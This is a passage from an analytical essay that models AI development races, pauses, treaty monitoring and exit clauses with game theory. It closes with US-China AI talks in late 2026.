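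If OpenAI has fallen short, its rivals have little reason to punish it. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access in response, but that would damage its own reputation and make nobody safer. Journalists and independent researchers have criticised OpenAI instead, and they lose little by doing so. Their criticism may embarrass OpenAI into widening the access it gives, but cannot compel it to.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes replacing that pressure with law, which would bind even developers that had made no promises. The measures listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* include compulsory embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and independent tests after which the government could block an unsafe model. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports and audits but doubts that anyone has worked out how to make them effective, since a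 company could produce a report that met the rules while evading its purpose.

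## States: treaties, regulation and who goes first

Only governments can make embedded evaluators, or any other precaution, compulsory for every developer in a country. If a rule slows them all equally, none of them has to go first. But a government that slows its own developers still has to worry about foreign ones, and no higher authority can impose a common rule on governments. A state can refuse to sign a treaty or break one it has signed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that a great power would obey an AI treaty mainly to protect its reputation.

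States are also far less equal than the leading developers. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth, while most countries produce less than 1%.

### Whether the largest state pays

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked why some members of an alliance pay more than others. A force that deters an attack on one member deters attacks on all, so it is a public good within the alliance. The largest member has the most to protect, so it buys more than any other member would buy alone. The smaller members then have most of the protection they want without paying for it. Olson and Zeckhauser found that the larger members of NATO tended to spend a higher percentage of their national income on defence.

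Suppose each unit of protection against AI accidents costs 10, and the United States receives a quarter of the benefit and China a sixth.

| Unit | Worth to the world | Worth to the United States | Worth to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 25 | 16.7 |
| Second | 80 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Third | 55 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Fourth | 45 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Fifth | 30 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Sixth | 15 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

China would buy two units if it were alone, but the United States buys four, and a fifth is worth only 5 to China. China therefore buys none, and the United States pays for all four. This is too few for the world, because all six units are worth more than they cost.

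This reasoning suits safety research, testing and devices for checking compliance with treaties, because one country's spending can replace another's. The evidence is mixed even there. American companies publish most of the safety research counted by the Future of Life Institute, but Britain, with an economy about an eighth the size of America's, funds one of the leading government testing institutes.

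Olson and Zeckhauser's theory applies much less well to slowing down AI development. NATO's members were glad to see each other protected, whereas the United States and China each count the other's progress as a loss. The country with the most advanced developers also gives up the most by stopping them. And the largest economy doesn't necessarily have the most to lose from a catastrophe, since China has about 17% of the world's people and the United States about 4%. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect the United States to pay for research, but little reason to expect either country to slow down for the other's benefit.

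### When only the front-runner pauses

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest alone would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically important work. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses gives up some speed for safety but can still win. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins.

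A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. The front-runner's lead in capability raises its chance of winning.

Four outcomes are possible. In "preemption", both states race. In "trust", each will pause if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. In "subversion", the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. In "safe harmony", both pause. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the stronger state usually wins. The first column gives the front-runner's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and the other columns give the values of C that lead to each outcome.

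| Front-runner's chance | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Subversion comes closest to a volunteer with a free-rider. Suppose the front-runner's chance is 88% and C is 2, which means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. Each cell lists the front-runner's payoff first and the laggard's second.

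| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Front-runner pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Front-runner races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The front-runner does better by pausing, and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the front-runner pauses, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% when both race to about 6%. The pause raises the laggard's payoff by 0.41 but the front-runner's by only 0.06, because the front-runner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%.

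The two states are more like one of Olson's "privileged" groups, in which one member gains enough to act alone, than like a group facing a volunteer's dilemma. The laggard would race even if the front-runner did too, and the two states do not dispute who should go first.

The front-runner pauses alone only if its lead is large, which in the winner-takes-all example means at least a 79% chance of winning. When the states are closer, both race unless C is high, because each fears being overtaken. A smaller prize for winning makes it easier to agree to pause. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the value, two equal states could agree to pause once C was above 0.8 instead of 1.6.

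Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, not on measurements of how racing affects safety. Another quantity in their model, which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, only makes it harder to predict which state wins, because one of them always wins in the formulas. The preprint is unreviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

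Governments' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more fearful, citing opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risk by 28 countries, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety the same year. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

### Two equal states

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race with no front-runner. Two identical countries each choose between normal development and faster development that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B from using the technology later.

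A simplified version shows how the game changes with the risk. Suppose a country that speeds up alone is certain to finish first, and two countries that make the same choice have equal chances. If the winner has sped up, both countries bear an extra expected loss of K. With A at 100 and B at 40, the payoffs are:

| | Other country: normal | Other country: faster |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 70 | 40 − K |
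| **Faster** | 100 − K | 70 − K |

If the other country speeds up, doing the same is better by 30 whatever the value of K, but if the other country develops normally, speeding up is better only when K is below 30. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when K is below 30 and a stag hunt when it is above. This agrees with Abraham and colleagues' main result that when the perceived risks are larger than the advantage of being first, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

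In this version, neither country volunteers, because holding back would achieve nothing if the other sped up and won. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a front-runner can pause and still win, so pausing lowers the risk. A lone state therefore has a reason to hold back only if it can slow down without losing the race.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that states face a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It argues that states race because they believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the same belief makes racing extremely dangerous. A state that expected its rival to gain such an advantage might go to war to prevent it. Developers do not normally have this option. The risk of war gives the leading state another reason to reassure its rivals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*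 (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race could make cooperation possible.

### Regulating first

A government can regulate its own market without waiting for others. The European Union did so with its AI Act of 2024, which Abraham and colleagues call the first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The EU has a large economy to protect but is home to only one of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades, France's Mistral. Slowing frontier AI development would therefore do little harm to European AI companies, although Europeans might wait longer for new products.

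California is in the opposite position because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there. A strict law could threaten the state's jobs and tax revenue while protecting people everywhere. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The law he signed a year later relies more on disclosure, which costs developers less.

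When one government regulates AI, how much other places benefit depends on whether companies can limit their compliance to that government's territory. Anyone can read a safety report that California requires. If a company changes how it trains a model to satisfy one government, users elsewhere normally get the safer model too. But a company can also easily comply by withholding a finished product from that one country.

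In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California's strict car exhaust rules spread to other places, partly because carmakers wanted to keep selling in such a large market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford similarly argues that EU rules will spread when companies cannot afford to give up European customers and find it cheaper to make one product for everyone.

The record of technology companies is less encouraging. In 2018, shortly before a new European privacy law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America off contracts with its Irish subsidiary. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with better privacy information and an age check. OpenAI also added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, but only for European users. In 2024 Meta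 said it would not release a forthcoming model in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable.

None of these companies moved its headquarters. The AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so they could not avoid it by moving. A rule about where companies may train models would be easier to escape, because they can build data centres elsewhere. These examples also concern privacy and access to products, so they are only indirect evidence about rules that slow frontier AI development.

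*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if the leading country slowed its developers. Gan adds a foreign rival, six months behind, to a race like the one in the earlier three-developer model. At first, the rival gets 81% of its progress from techniques that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the rival soon has less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A country may therefore be able to pause for longer than its lead suggests.

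The next table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world if the leading country regulates and the follower keeps racing. The last column assumes that the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader finishes the race.

| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe if the race ends when one country finishes | Catastrophe if the follower continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
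| A 12-month pause with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing for capability research and 25% for safety research | 41% | 86% |
| A delay before developers use new models in research | 87% | 97% |
| A limit on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

Two of the rules in the first column increase the risk, although both make the leader's own AI safer. They slow the leader most in the late stages of the race, so the follower catches up when the most dangerous systems are running. Delaying the use of new models in research resembles the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Gan's result applies to one particular delay, and a shorter one might do less harm. Still, the result shows why a rule that works in one country may fail in a race between two.

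In the first column, the leader's 12-month pause looks like a successful act of volunteering, because the risk is 29% when it pauses alone and would be 27% if both countries paused. But a lone leader has no time left after 12 months, whereas two countries could continue to 24 months and reduce the risk to 7%. In the last column, a country has much less reason to go first, because a year's pause by the leader leaves most of the risk in place if the follower's system remains dangerous whoever finishes first.

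### Why a verified pause gets harder to keep

Two countries that agree to pause each have a reason to continue in secret. Gan gives them these payoffs:

| | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. Inspectors might count chips, audit data centres and allow large training runs only in places they can check. If they discover cheating early enough, the honest country resumes development and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A cheat then expects no more than the 2.5 it would get by complying if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32%:

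0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

That is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. A government that found this risk unacceptable would need much stricter monitoring.

The difficulty grows because countries keep installing chips during the pause. The follower's capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and takes less time to reach the leader's level. Inspectors therefore have less time to find it and have to search more intensively. The next table shows the burden this puts on each country. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept a burden greater than that.

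| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the cost of monitoring passes 1.5. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. The limit would fall to 10.9 months if either there were a two-month delay in responding to a discovery or computing power doubled every three months instead of every six. If the treaty required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, complying would be worth more to both and the agreement could last 25.5 months.

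These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that overtaking the other country for a while is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after it resumes. A country that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to cheat.

The follower's own research matters more than the size of the gap. In the main example, that research produces only as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would. A follower six months behind, with half the leader's computing power and no need to copy, could catch up in six months from the start, and no agreement would then be possible at the standard monitoring cost. If China can do much more of its own research than Gan assumes, a pause with the United States would be harder to sustain than in the main example.

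Fear of a catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. The threat to resume development deters cheating only if the honest country would carry it out. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race. If it were 80%, as in the simulation, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to resume racing. Safety research during the pause would make the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement could then hold until about month 10. If the chance were 28%, avoiding a race would be worth too little to justify monitoring, and the agreement would end almost as soon as it began.

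Monitoring may have drawbacks beyond the resources it uses, which are all that Gan counts. Gan notes an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify it can threaten a country's security. For example, inspectors who check a data centre for forbidden training might also learn about its military work.

### Ending an agreement

Finke considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that would limit the computing power used to train any one AI. Better data and algorithms would still allow some progress. The signatories would need to decide when to raise the limit, which would be hard because they may disagree about which dangers the treaty is meant to reduce.

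A fixed end date for the limit is easy to check, but the danger may remain when that date arrives, and companies could prepare to race as soon as it does. The signatories could instead wait until AI incidents become rare. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could then cause incidents deliberately, and a good record with today's systems would not show that stronger ones were safe. Waiting for enough progress in safety research fits the treaty's purpose best, but experts do not agree on how much is enough.

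Finke therefore recommends limiting the treaty to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree after five years, they could end the treaty or extend it for two more years.

Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example can last. The comparison is rough because Finke's treaty would restrict training less severely than Gan's pause. But a five-year treaty would probably need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or some limit on the growth of computing power.

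Any signatory to Finke's treaty could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. The event Finke has in mind is a country outside the treaty catching up with the members while benefiting from the lower risk. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should let the members respond before such a country overtakes them.

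States have used such clauses before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not recognise the withdrawal. The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined it and given notice that it will leave again. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

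But an easy exit has some advantages. A state that can leave legally has less reason to cheat, and four months' notice gives the others a warning they would not get from a secret programme. An easy exit also makes a state more willing to sign if its opinion of the danger may change quickly.

### The United States and China in late 2026

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, which his administration calls superintelligence, or SI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But in September 2026 he agreed to discuss its dangers with China, and the two countries announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and China's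 State Council said the next exchange would take place in November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the visit to advance the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the promised exchange or whether officials also held a separate session.

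The main result Bessent announced was narrower than those aims. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

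Each country has its own reasons to keep people in charge of its weapons, since a mistaken attack could start a war. But an army that lets machines decide can act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI for this speed, and that commanders under pressure might rely on its recommendations. Neither side can easily tell from outside whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's, so the promise to keep people in charge offers less assurance than a limit that inspectors could check.

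The agreement also did nothing to slow development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American developers had to stay ahead because they provided the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said the two countries would work together on "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also said that the United States was leading "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins".

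In Roussel and colleagues' terms, Trump's last remark puts W close to 1, and his claim about the American lead puts the United States near the bottom row of their first table. A front-runner in that position should pause even if its rival races, because it would probably win anyway. The United States has not paused, perhaps because American officials are less sure of their lead than they say, or think racing carries much less than a 15% risk. A pause might also slow American development more than the model assumes.

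The two governments could still gain from sharing warnings while they compete. Neither would have to slow down to use an incident channel, and a country could protect itself by warning the other about a rogue AI that might cross borders. But a government that caused an incident might keep quiet to avoid blame, as China did during the SARS outbreak.

The United States is meanwhile trying to widen its lead. On 16 November its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens the time it needs to catch up from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the spread of techniques from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. A longer catch-up time would give the United States longer to pause alone and more time to detect cheating on a treaty. But a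 wider lead could also make China less willing to keep the treaty. If the leader expected to gain 55% of the control from a race instead of half, the follower would gain less by cooperating, and Gan's agreement would last only 10.8 months.
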